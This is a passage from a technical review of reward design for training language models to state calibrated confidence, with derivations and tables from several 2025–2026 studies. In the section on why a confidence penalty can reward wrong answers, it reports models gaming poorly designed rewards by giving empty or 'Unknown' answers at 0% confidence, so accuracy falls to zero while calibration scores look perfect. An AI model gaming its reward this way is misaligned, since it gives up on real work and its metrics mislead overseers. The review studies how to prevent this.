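f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)²

g(c) = −c²

Substituting these into the expected reward gives

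E = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so accurate confidence is best. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, giving A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, giving B with 40% confidence earns 0.16, and giving A with 95% confidence earns 0.24.

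Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with source passages, and removed some of the relevant passages so that many questions were hard to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

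| Method, tested on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with answer probability as confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate 7B classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

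The model rewarded only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. RLCR removed nearly all of that overconfidence while lowering accuracy by about one point, and it did slightly better than a separate classifier as large as the model.

The gain in discrimination is smaller. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 could come from lowering every confidence by the same amount. Answer probability had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR, and rescaling it might have closed much of the gap in ECE, but the comparison didn't include rescaling.

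RLCR improved discrimination more on mathematics problems, where answer probability was almost uninformative (AUROC 0.52). AUROC rose from 0.47 with the correctness reward to 0.67, and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy stayed at about 73%. The model's analyses of its uncertainty were often generic, so in another version the researchers first fine-tuned it on 500 more specific analyses written with the help of DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC to 0.78, the same as a separate classifier.

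RLCR also makes replies longer. On HotpotQA the model wrote 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness. Leaving out the uncertainty analysis at test time cut the length to 113 tokens and raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward mattered much more than the analysis, since asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

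RLCR improved calibration more for OLMo-2 7B than for Qwen3-8B. With OLMo-2 7B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after correctness training. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23, compared with 0.36 after correctness training, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

### Why a penalty on confidence can reward wrong answers

Squared error alone, with f(c) = −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and g(c) = −c² for a wrong one, can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt. Because squared error is a proper scoring rule, stating c = p is best for any given answer, but the expected reward is then −p(1 − p). An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore receives −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives 0, the highest possible reward.

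Adding a reward for correctness fixes this only if the penalty isn't too large. If the penalty is twice the squared error, then f(c) = 1 − 2(1 − c)² and g(c) = −2c². The best expected reward for an answer is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong.

| Reward | Honest answer, p = 0.6 | Honest answer, p = 0.3 | Deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence |
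|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| RLCR | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Squared error only | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.07 | −0.31 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues used the squared error alone as the reward for a model that had already learned to answer 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.

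### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which pairs of f and g avoid this problem. For smooth functions, there are three conditions:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c for every c between 0 and 1. Call this common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

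The first condition comes from requiring c = p to maximize the expected reward. The derivative with respect to c must be zero there, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, which rearranges to the equation above. The second condition means that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. If h(c) is always negative, c = p is the only best choice, but if h(c) is zero everywhere, as when the reward depends only on correctness, every confidence is equally good.

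The third condition keeps the model trying to answer correctly. Let V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) be the expected reward for an answer with accurate confidence. Differentiating gives

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)

The last two terms cancel because of the first condition, leaving V′(p) = f(p) − g(p). A better answer therefore never lowers the reward as long as f is at least as large as g. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, checking this near c = 0 is enough.

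For RLCR, h(c) = −2 and f(0) = g(0) = 0, so RLCR only just meets the third condition. If the penalty is k times the squared error, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the largest k that meets the condition is 1.

Log loss has no safe multiple if confidence c can be arbitrarily close to 0, because ln c falls without limit. It can be made safe by setting a fixed minimum confidence above 0 and scaling the penalty down enough. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the minimum was 1/202, or about 0.5%, and multiplying the log loss by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, made it safe.

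### Gaming in practice

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, with different rewards. They used two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, as well as HotpotQA and a modified HotpotQA with two passages removed at random. The modified questions are harder if the missing passages contain facts needed for the answer. They trained only Qwen2.5 3B on all four datasets, and the table gives its accuracy on modified HotpotQA.

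| Reward | When giving up earns more | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | Never | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | Never, at the allowed confidences | 63% | 42% | 21% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | p below 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus log loss | p below 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Squared error or log loss only | p below 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

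With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because more of the hard questions have a chance of success below 50%. The models sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

The same reward had very different effects on other datasets. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero at every level of difficulty, although training on correctness alone reached 39% to 53%. On BigMath, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard questions, where the correctness-trained model was right only 32% of the time and many answers should have been worth abandoning. Damani and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained with correctness minus log loss on their version of HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But the same reward drove accuracy to zero on an invented task of predicting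 random draws, where the model was nearly always unsure.

The theory identifies which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether a model will learn it in training. Training can reinforce giving up only after the model has tried it, so the outcome may depend on how often the model does so early on. A reward that can't be gamed is safer, because overall accuracy may still rise while accuracy on hard questions falls, and a developer could easily miss the problem.

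A model that gives up by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence is not making a confident error, and some developers would want that reply whenever a model is probably wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest setting a threshold t, below which abstaining is better, by subtracting constants from a safe reward. Right answers then earn f(c) − f(t) and wrong ones earn g(c) − g(t). With RLCR, however, an honest answer would have an expected reward of (p − t)², while a wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn t². Answering would then be better only when p is above 2t, and never if t is 50% or more. Leaving RLCR unchanged and adding a reward of t² for abstaining would be simpler. An honest answer has an expected reward of p², so the model would answer only when p is above t.

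### Rewarding only the confidence

Another way to prevent gaming is to stop the reward from affecting the answers. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026), the model first generates an answer, then states a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Only the confidence step is trained. The reward is log loss with the sign reversed, so f(c) = ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c), with c limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. This reward fails the third condition, but that doesn't matter because training never rewards the model for changing its answer.

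The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63% |
| Agreement between ten answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62% |
| Probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63% |

The rise in AUROC is the most important result, because lowering all confidences equally couldn't produce it. After training, a single stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between ten answers did, and required only a few extra tokens. Training took a week on a single Nvidia A40 graphics processor.

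The method also improved discrimination in four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, raising AUROC from 0.56–0.68 to 0.86–0.91. Calibration was less consistent, with an ECE of 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.13 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5 3B. A probe had a lower ECE in all four models. On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69.

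Training only the confidence may work less well for reasoning models. Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the squared error. They started from their correctness-trained model and rewarded only the uncertainty analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that correctness training may have made the model a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring rules, so they don't show which approach is better in general.

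### Averaging a penalty over many thresholds

The penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers works for only one threshold at a time. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first released in December 2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues wanted one model that would suit users with any threshold. They first put a random threshold in each training prompt, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

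They then had the model state a confidence instead, and calculated what it would have earned at every threshold if it had answered whenever c was at least t and abstained otherwise. They rescaled the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the break-even point at t. Averaging over all thresholds with equal weight gives

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 1 dt + ∫_c¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2c − c²

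wrong answer: ∫₀ᶜ (−1) dt + ∫_c¹ (2t − 1) dt = −c²

Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is exactly the RLCR reward.

BAS also averages over thresholds but, unlike RLCR, doesn't rescale the payoffs. A right answer always earns 1 point more than abstaining in BAS, but in RLCR it earns 0.2 points more at a threshold of 90% and 1.8 points more at a threshold of 10%. RLCR is therefore the same as BAS with each threshold t weighted by 2(1 − t), so thresholds above 90% get only 1% of the total weight, compared with 10% in BAS.

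Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their three conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers. The choice of reward therefore determines how much weight cautious users get.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. This produces a log-loss reward with a bonus for correctness and limits on confidence, much like the safe log reward that Tan and colleagues tested. Wu and Liu's team trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The last column shows how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds.

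| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | Log loss | AUROC | Ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29% | 0.63 | 2.32 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| Correctness reward | 36% | 0.56 | 1.87 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Squared-error reward (same as RLCR) | 40% | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Log reward | 36% | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, stated confidence | 68% | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.2 |

Training made a 4-billion-parameter model much better than GPT-5 at recognising which of its own answers were wrong. GPT-5 would still be more useful for these problems because it solves many more of them. Averaged over thresholds, GPT-5 gives about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.7 for the small model trained with the log reward.

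The model trained with the log reward filters out more wrong answers than the one trained with the squared-error reward, but the results don't show that its confidence is better. Its AUROC is lower and, surprisingly, its log loss is worse, which suggests that it gives more answers with extreme and mistaken confidence. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the log-reward model was trained with GRPO and the squared-error model with PPO.

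PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward while the model learns. When the reward depends only on correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME, this estimate had a smoothed ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.88, without any special reward. Using it requires keeping the critic after training, and the model's own output still includes no useful confidence estimate.

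### From overconfident to underconfident

Accurate confidence is the best policy under every reward that strictly meets the conditions, but the rewards differ in how much they penalize inaccurate confidence. Tan and colleagues order them by whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence less. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating 90% or 50% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. "Overconfidence-4" and "Underconfidence-4" are their names for two adjustable rewards, and they call the BAS formula the "Brier-log hybrid".

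| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| BAS | 0.130 | 0.047 |

BAS penalises overconfidence of 20 points almost three times as much as underconfidence of 20 points. The expected reward is linear in p, so a model that thinks p is equally likely to be 50% or 90% does best by stating 70% under any of the strict rewards. Tan and colleagues are therefore not quite right that BAS gives a model that is unsure of p an incentive to state a lower confidence. The asymmetry matters when the model can't state its best estimate reliably. For example, if its stated confidence varies at random by 20 points either way, the model does better under BAS by centring that variation below the true probability.

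Training is imperfect in this way. As predicted, rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to produce more overconfident models. This held across models and datasets, except for Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format. The effect was also uneven. On BigMath, RLCR and BAS both produced well-calibrated models, so the extra penalty for overconfidence made little visible difference.

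The BAS reward may also make accuracy harder to learn. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions was 33%, 23% and 29% under BAS, compared with 51%, 38% and 40% under RLCR. The model can't have increased its reward by giving worse answers, because BAS always rewards better answers more, though perhaps not by much. Raising the chance of being right from 40% to 50% adds 0.06 to the expected reward under BAS, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.10 under correctness alone. This weaker incentive could slow learning on hard questions. However, these results come from one model on one dataset, and BAS lowered accuracy by at most 3 points on the other three datasets.

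### Which reward suits a user who fears confident errors most?

In theory, BAS or log loss is better than RLCR for a user who acts only on near-certain answers. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating 99% confidence instead of 90% lowers the expected reward by only 0.008 under RLCR, but by 0.14 under either BAS or unscaled log loss. RLCR therefore does little to train a model to distinguish 90% from 99%, a difference that matters greatly to this user.

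The scale used to state confidence also matters. On the 0 to 10 scale in *Rewarding Doubt*, log loss makes 10 a better choice than 9 only when the answer has about a 98% chance of being right, while squared error requires only 95%. Under either loss, the model can't use this scale to distinguish 98% from 99.9%, so a user who needs that distinction would need to train the model to state finer percentages.

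If a developer is satisfied with the model's answers, the best choice is probably to train only the stated confidence, using BAS or log loss. Because the answers aren't being trained, the severe penalty for confident errors can't encourage the model to give up, and a weak incentive for accuracy doesn't matter. BAS has the advantage of being lenient about low confidence in right answers, which this developer can tolerate. Only log loss has been tested in this setting, in *Rewarding Doubt*.

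If the model still has to learn to answer, RLCR is the safer starting point because it has kept accuracy close to that of correctness training in most tests. The scaled log reward is a reasonable alternative. In tests by Tan and colleagues on Qwen2.5 3B, it kept accuracy within about a point of that of correctness training on every dataset. A developer could also train with RLCR first and then train only the confidence with BAS, although none of these studies tried that combination.

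The evidence for preferring BAS or log loss remains mostly theoretical. The four studies compare rewards mainly by ECE, AUROC and similar averages. Wu, Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring confident errors directly, by plotting accuracy among the answers above each confidence threshold. With the squared-error reward, this accuracy was nearly always at least as high as the threshold. A direct test would be to train the same model with the same algorithm on each reward, then compare how many of its most confident answers are wrong at equal coverage.

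## What does calibration training teach, and does it carry over to new tasks?

A model trained for calibration learns how often it is right on questions close to its training data. On other questions, it mostly learns to report how consistently it would give the same answer. Consistency is a useful guide on new subjects, but it can't reveal an error that the model would repeat every time. The result also depends on which confidence values the model used before training, because RL can only reward values that the model produces.

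### Confidence values before RL

If a model almost never states 30% confidence, RL has little chance to teach it when 30% would be accurate. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B to about 37,000 mathematics questions, with ten responses per question. The models' stated confidence clustered on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%.

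Their explanation treats stating a confidence as a choice from a fixed list. Suppose the model states value i with probability π(i), and doing so earns an expected reward u(i). Behind each value is an internal score that training raises or lowers. The slope that drives this change is

slope for value i = π(i) × (u(i) − average reward)

Because of the factor π(i), a rarely sampled value gets almost no training signal, however good it is. For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the reward is the negative squared error. The model states 95% in 99 of 100 samples and 30% in the other. The average reward is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%, but the slope for 30% is only 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the slope would be 0.106, about 25 times as large.

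The signal is also erratic, because these training runs sampled eight responses per question and a value with a 1% probability appears in only about 8% of such groups. The slope grows as the value becomes more common, so the formula implies that learning starts slowly but is not permanently blocked. Wang and colleagues argue that training usually ends before the model gets past this slow start.

RL can lower expected calibration error (ECE) by shifting the model's confidence on all answers from one high value to a slightly lower one, but this doesn't help the model give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In training runs with three RL methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

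The training curves probably overstate the problem. On eight held-out mathematics tests, RLCR, which rewards correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. The training curves most likely differ because the training runs discarded questions on which all eight responses were right or all were wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. The results on MinervaMath, one of the harder tests, fit the explanation better. RLCR halved ECE on that test, from 0.48 to 0.23, but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.62.

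### How CalibSFT widens the range

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a pre-RL stage of supervised fine-tuning that starts the model with a wide range of confidence values.

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and an automatic checker marks the answers.
2. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong).
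3. The target replaces the confidence that the model stated. The reasoning and the answer stay as they were.
4. The researchers draw the same number of responses for every target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
5. Fine-tuning trains the model on the confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is right.
6. RL then proceeds as usual.

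If the model solves a question 30 times out of 50, its right responses get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The average target is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, which matches the success rate. Mixing the success rate with correctness therefore keeps the average accurate for the question while separating right attempts from wrong ones. In a smaller comparison, the mixture gave an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics after fine-tuning, against 0.73 for the success rate alone and 0.68 for correctness alone.

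Balanced sampling distorts that average because it changes how often each kind of response appears. This may be why CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence far too low on easy questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model was right 95% of the time but had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.03 before training. RLCR brought the ECE back to 0.03.

A version that also imitated the wrong solutions was just as accurate (58.5%), but its AUROC was lower, at 0.77 instead of 0.80.

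### Results on Qwen3-8B

The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests, which resemble the training data, and eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which don't.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
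| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

On unfamiliar tests, fine-tuning alone made the model less overconfident, but its confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, a loss that RL reversed. Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five RL methods in the comparison, and accuracy rose slightly. For RLCR, three quarters of the accuracy gain outside mathematics came from a single reasoning test, where RLCR cut accuracy from 53% to 32% on its own but only to 42% after CalibSFT.

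Wang and colleagues also measured how many questions a model could answer under a guaranteed error limit. With at most 10% of accepted answers wrong, a model trained with RLCR alone could answer 31% of the mathematics questions, and one trained with CalibSFT before RLCR could answer 63%. On the other tests, the RLCR-only model could not answer any questions even with a 20% error limit. Adding CalibSFT raised the share answered to 20%, compared with 55% for a perfect ranking.

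Confidence estimates remain poor on obscure facts. On NQOpen, a set of factual questions, the combined method had an accuracy of 24% and a Brier score of 0.264. Stating 24% confidence for every answer would have given a better (lower) score of about 0.18.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the wider range of values. The researchers fine-tuned a version without balanced sampling, which had a slightly worse ECE (0.164 versus 0.142) and a slightly better AUROC (0.817 versus 0.799). But they compared the two versions only before RL, where the wider range is supposed to help. Running RL from both versions would show how much it contributes.

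Fine-tuning took 9 GPU-hours and RLCR took 127, but generating the 50 responses per question took another 147. Generating ten responses per question would take about 32 GPU-hours, and developers can reuse the responses for later runs.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) addresses a different weakness of RLCR. RLCR gives the whole response one reward, so a penalty for bad confidence also affects the reasoning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making confident responses less likely lowers average confidence but also makes right answers less likely.

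Their derivation of the calibration step assumes the model's accuracy is fixed, although higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap. The proof shows how the two goals can conflict during training, but not that they always do.

DCPO avoids the conflict by training the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence only for calibration. It doesn't apply the calibration reward to the answer, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing extra. The confidence target combines the response's own correctness with the share of correct responses in its group, the same two quantities that CalibSFT uses. In a group of eight, that share has one-eighth the variance of a single response's correctness.

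Ma and colleagues report that DCPO cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128. They also report that DCPO was as accurate as correctness training and 4.3% more accurate than RLCR. Wang and colleagues ran both DCPO and RLCR and didn't find this accuracy advantage. DCPO answered 64.7% of mathematics questions correctly and RLCR 65.3%, and both scored 44.0% on the other tests. DCPO also had a lower AUROC than RLCR. Separating the rewards is a sensible safeguard, but there is no reliable evidence yet that it works better than RLCR.

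### A failed experiment and its repair

Fine-tuning without RL also needs examples of low confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B that failed because it lacked them. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers set each question's confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right.

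Nearly all the remaining targets were very high, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95% confidence. On new trivia questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The project should have stopped at that point under its preregistered rules.

The researcher then tried again with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets. The model trained on the real targets almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, probably because 85% of the training questions had either no right answers or ten.

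After training, the model answered 498 of 1,000 test questions at 95% confidence, and about 114 of those answers were wrong. Before training, it had given more than 400 wrong answers at near-maximum confidence. Confident right answers also fell, from about 560 to 384. The model was still badly calibrated: answers given at 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and answers given at 5% confidence were right 22% of the time. Accuracy was 7.5 points lower than before training. The filtered version, which never saw a wrong answer in training, lost about as much accuracy, so imitating wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop.

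The result comes from one run of one small model, using a method chosen after the first had failed. The training targets were based on counts of right answers, which require an answer key, so they contained information beyond the model's agreement with itself, although the paper presents the result as compressing that agreement into a single number. On the broader MMLU exam, AUROC reached only 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the model's answer format also changed, which makes the increase hard to interpret.

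### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when it trains on its own accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions, so they could calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

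consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others. Its accuracy is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88. Confidence that tracks accuracy would be close to zero here, and confidence that tracks consistency would be high.

The team trained 10 small open models on questions from academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and held out whole topics for testing. Each model learned to predict its accuracy before answering, using a small add-on and a probe at the end of the network. Across the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of that rise may come from measuring confidence with a probe after training instead of using the confidence the models stated.

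The next table compares how closely the trained confidence correlated with accuracy and with consistency. A positive number means the correlation with accuracy was stronger, and a negative number means the correlation with consistency was stronger.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
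| Academic subjects or medicine | All three | −0.13 |

In medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On many questions the model reliably chose a wrong option, so its accuracy on them was close to zero. Its confidence on those questions was often high and never went below 25%, the level of random guessing.

Arithmetic is different because its topics resemble one another. The held-out topic was easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. Yax and colleagues also looked at 38,581 individual questions. Confidence tended to be closer to consistency on questions that were further in meaning from their nearest training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

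Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to every subject. Accuracy tracking came later, and in medicine and the academic subjects it applied only to the training questions. The researchers compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has watched the model and remembers which topics it is good at.

A probe at the end of the network might just read off the answer probabilities, which the model computes from the same activations. The team therefore repeated the study with the probe in the middle of the network. Models still tracked consistency, but accuracy tracking in arithmetic nearly disappeared, as did the relationship with distance (a correlation of 0.07). The finding about consistency is therefore more robust than the finding that distance determines whether a model tracks consistency or accuracy.

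Calibration has a serious limit when a model makes errors consistently. Suppose a model is fully consistent on 100 unfamiliar questions and gets 95 right. If it has no other information, the best it can do is state 95% confidence in every answer. It is then perfectly calibrated, but it makes five confident errors that look exactly like the 95 right answers.

This agrees with what Xi and colleagues found when they trained models on a probe's estimates, which also failed to identify wrong answers that a model repeated. However, the correlations don't prove that the trained confidence reflects only consistency. Even a good estimate of accuracy can correlate more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, because accuracy is partly unpredictable. A sharper test would compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers that it gives equally consistently.

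### Carrying over to another kind of confidence task

A model might also learn to state its confidence accurately without getting better at judging it in other ways. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answers a question and states its confidence. In the other, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

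They built the training targets from agreement among ten sampled answers. For stated confidence, they converted each level of agreement into the accuracy observed at that level. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, accuracy might be only 35% when eight of the ten answers agree. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on three subjects that were not in its training: popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine and law.

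| Task used in training | AUROC, misconceptions | AUROC, medicine | AUROC, law | ECE, misconceptions | ECE, medicine | ECE, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Stating confidence | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Comparing questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Training models to state their confidence also helped on new subjects, though the gains were modest and expected calibration error (ECE) rose on questions about misconceptions. But training models to state confidence did not make them better at comparing questions, or vice versa, which suggests that the two tasks do not draw on a single skill.

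Training on both tasks together gave GPT-4.1-mini the best stated confidence and also improved its comparisons. Llama's stated confidence improved too, but it was worse at comparing than a version trained on comparison alone (0.66 against 0.69, measured by agreement with the sampled answers). A developer who wants a model to state confidence, rank questions and abstain should therefore probably train and test each separately, though Steyvers and colleagues didn't test abstention.

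Training on these targets can't teach a model to notice its consistent errors, because within a dataset, every answer the model gives ten times out of ten gets about the same target, whether it is right or wrong. An ablation confirms that the ranking of answers by confidence comes from agreement. When the researchers trained on raw agreement without converting it into accuracy, ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 instead of 0.05, but discrimination across their tests hardly changed.

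The gains on familiar subjects look bigger than they would be in ordinary use. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, but the team had removed many questions with perfect agreement from both the training and test sets. This lowered accuracy and left much more overconfidence to correct.

Adding a little random noise to the CalibSFT targets raised the number of different confidence values that GPT-4.1-mini stated on trivia questions from 12 to 81, but ECE and AUROC stayed about the same. More varied values are therefore not an improvement in themselves. If they help, they probably do so by giving later RL more variation to learn from.

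### What a test at frontier scale would need

Nearly all the RL evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ran RL for only 160 steps. The two larger models that Steyvers and colleagues used were fine-tuned but had no RL on confidence. Almost all the questions were short and had answers that a program could check.

Calibration training could work better or worse on frontier models. They may have more information about their own errors, as GPT-4o did compared with Gemma 3 27B. But they have also had far more RL, and Gemini 3.1 Pro already states a confidence of 100 on most questions. A very accurate model's remaining errors may also be mostly consistent ones, which this kind of training handles worst.

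A developer would have to run the test, or give outsiders access to its training system. The test should compare four copies of one model, trained from the same starting point with the same computing budget. One copy would be trained with only the correctness reward, and another with a confidence reward as well. The other two would go through CalibSFT before training with the confidence reward, one with balanced sampling and one without. Rescaling the original model's confidence, using the same marked answers, would show how much of any gain is possible without retraining the model.

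The test questions should include whole subjects absent from the confidence training that differ from it by varying, measured amounts. Each model should answer every question about ten times so that researchers can separately analyze the answers it gives every time. If confidence still separates right from wrong answers in this group on unfamiliar subjects, the training has taught the model something beyond consistency. An AUROC near 0.5 in this group would mean that it hasn't.

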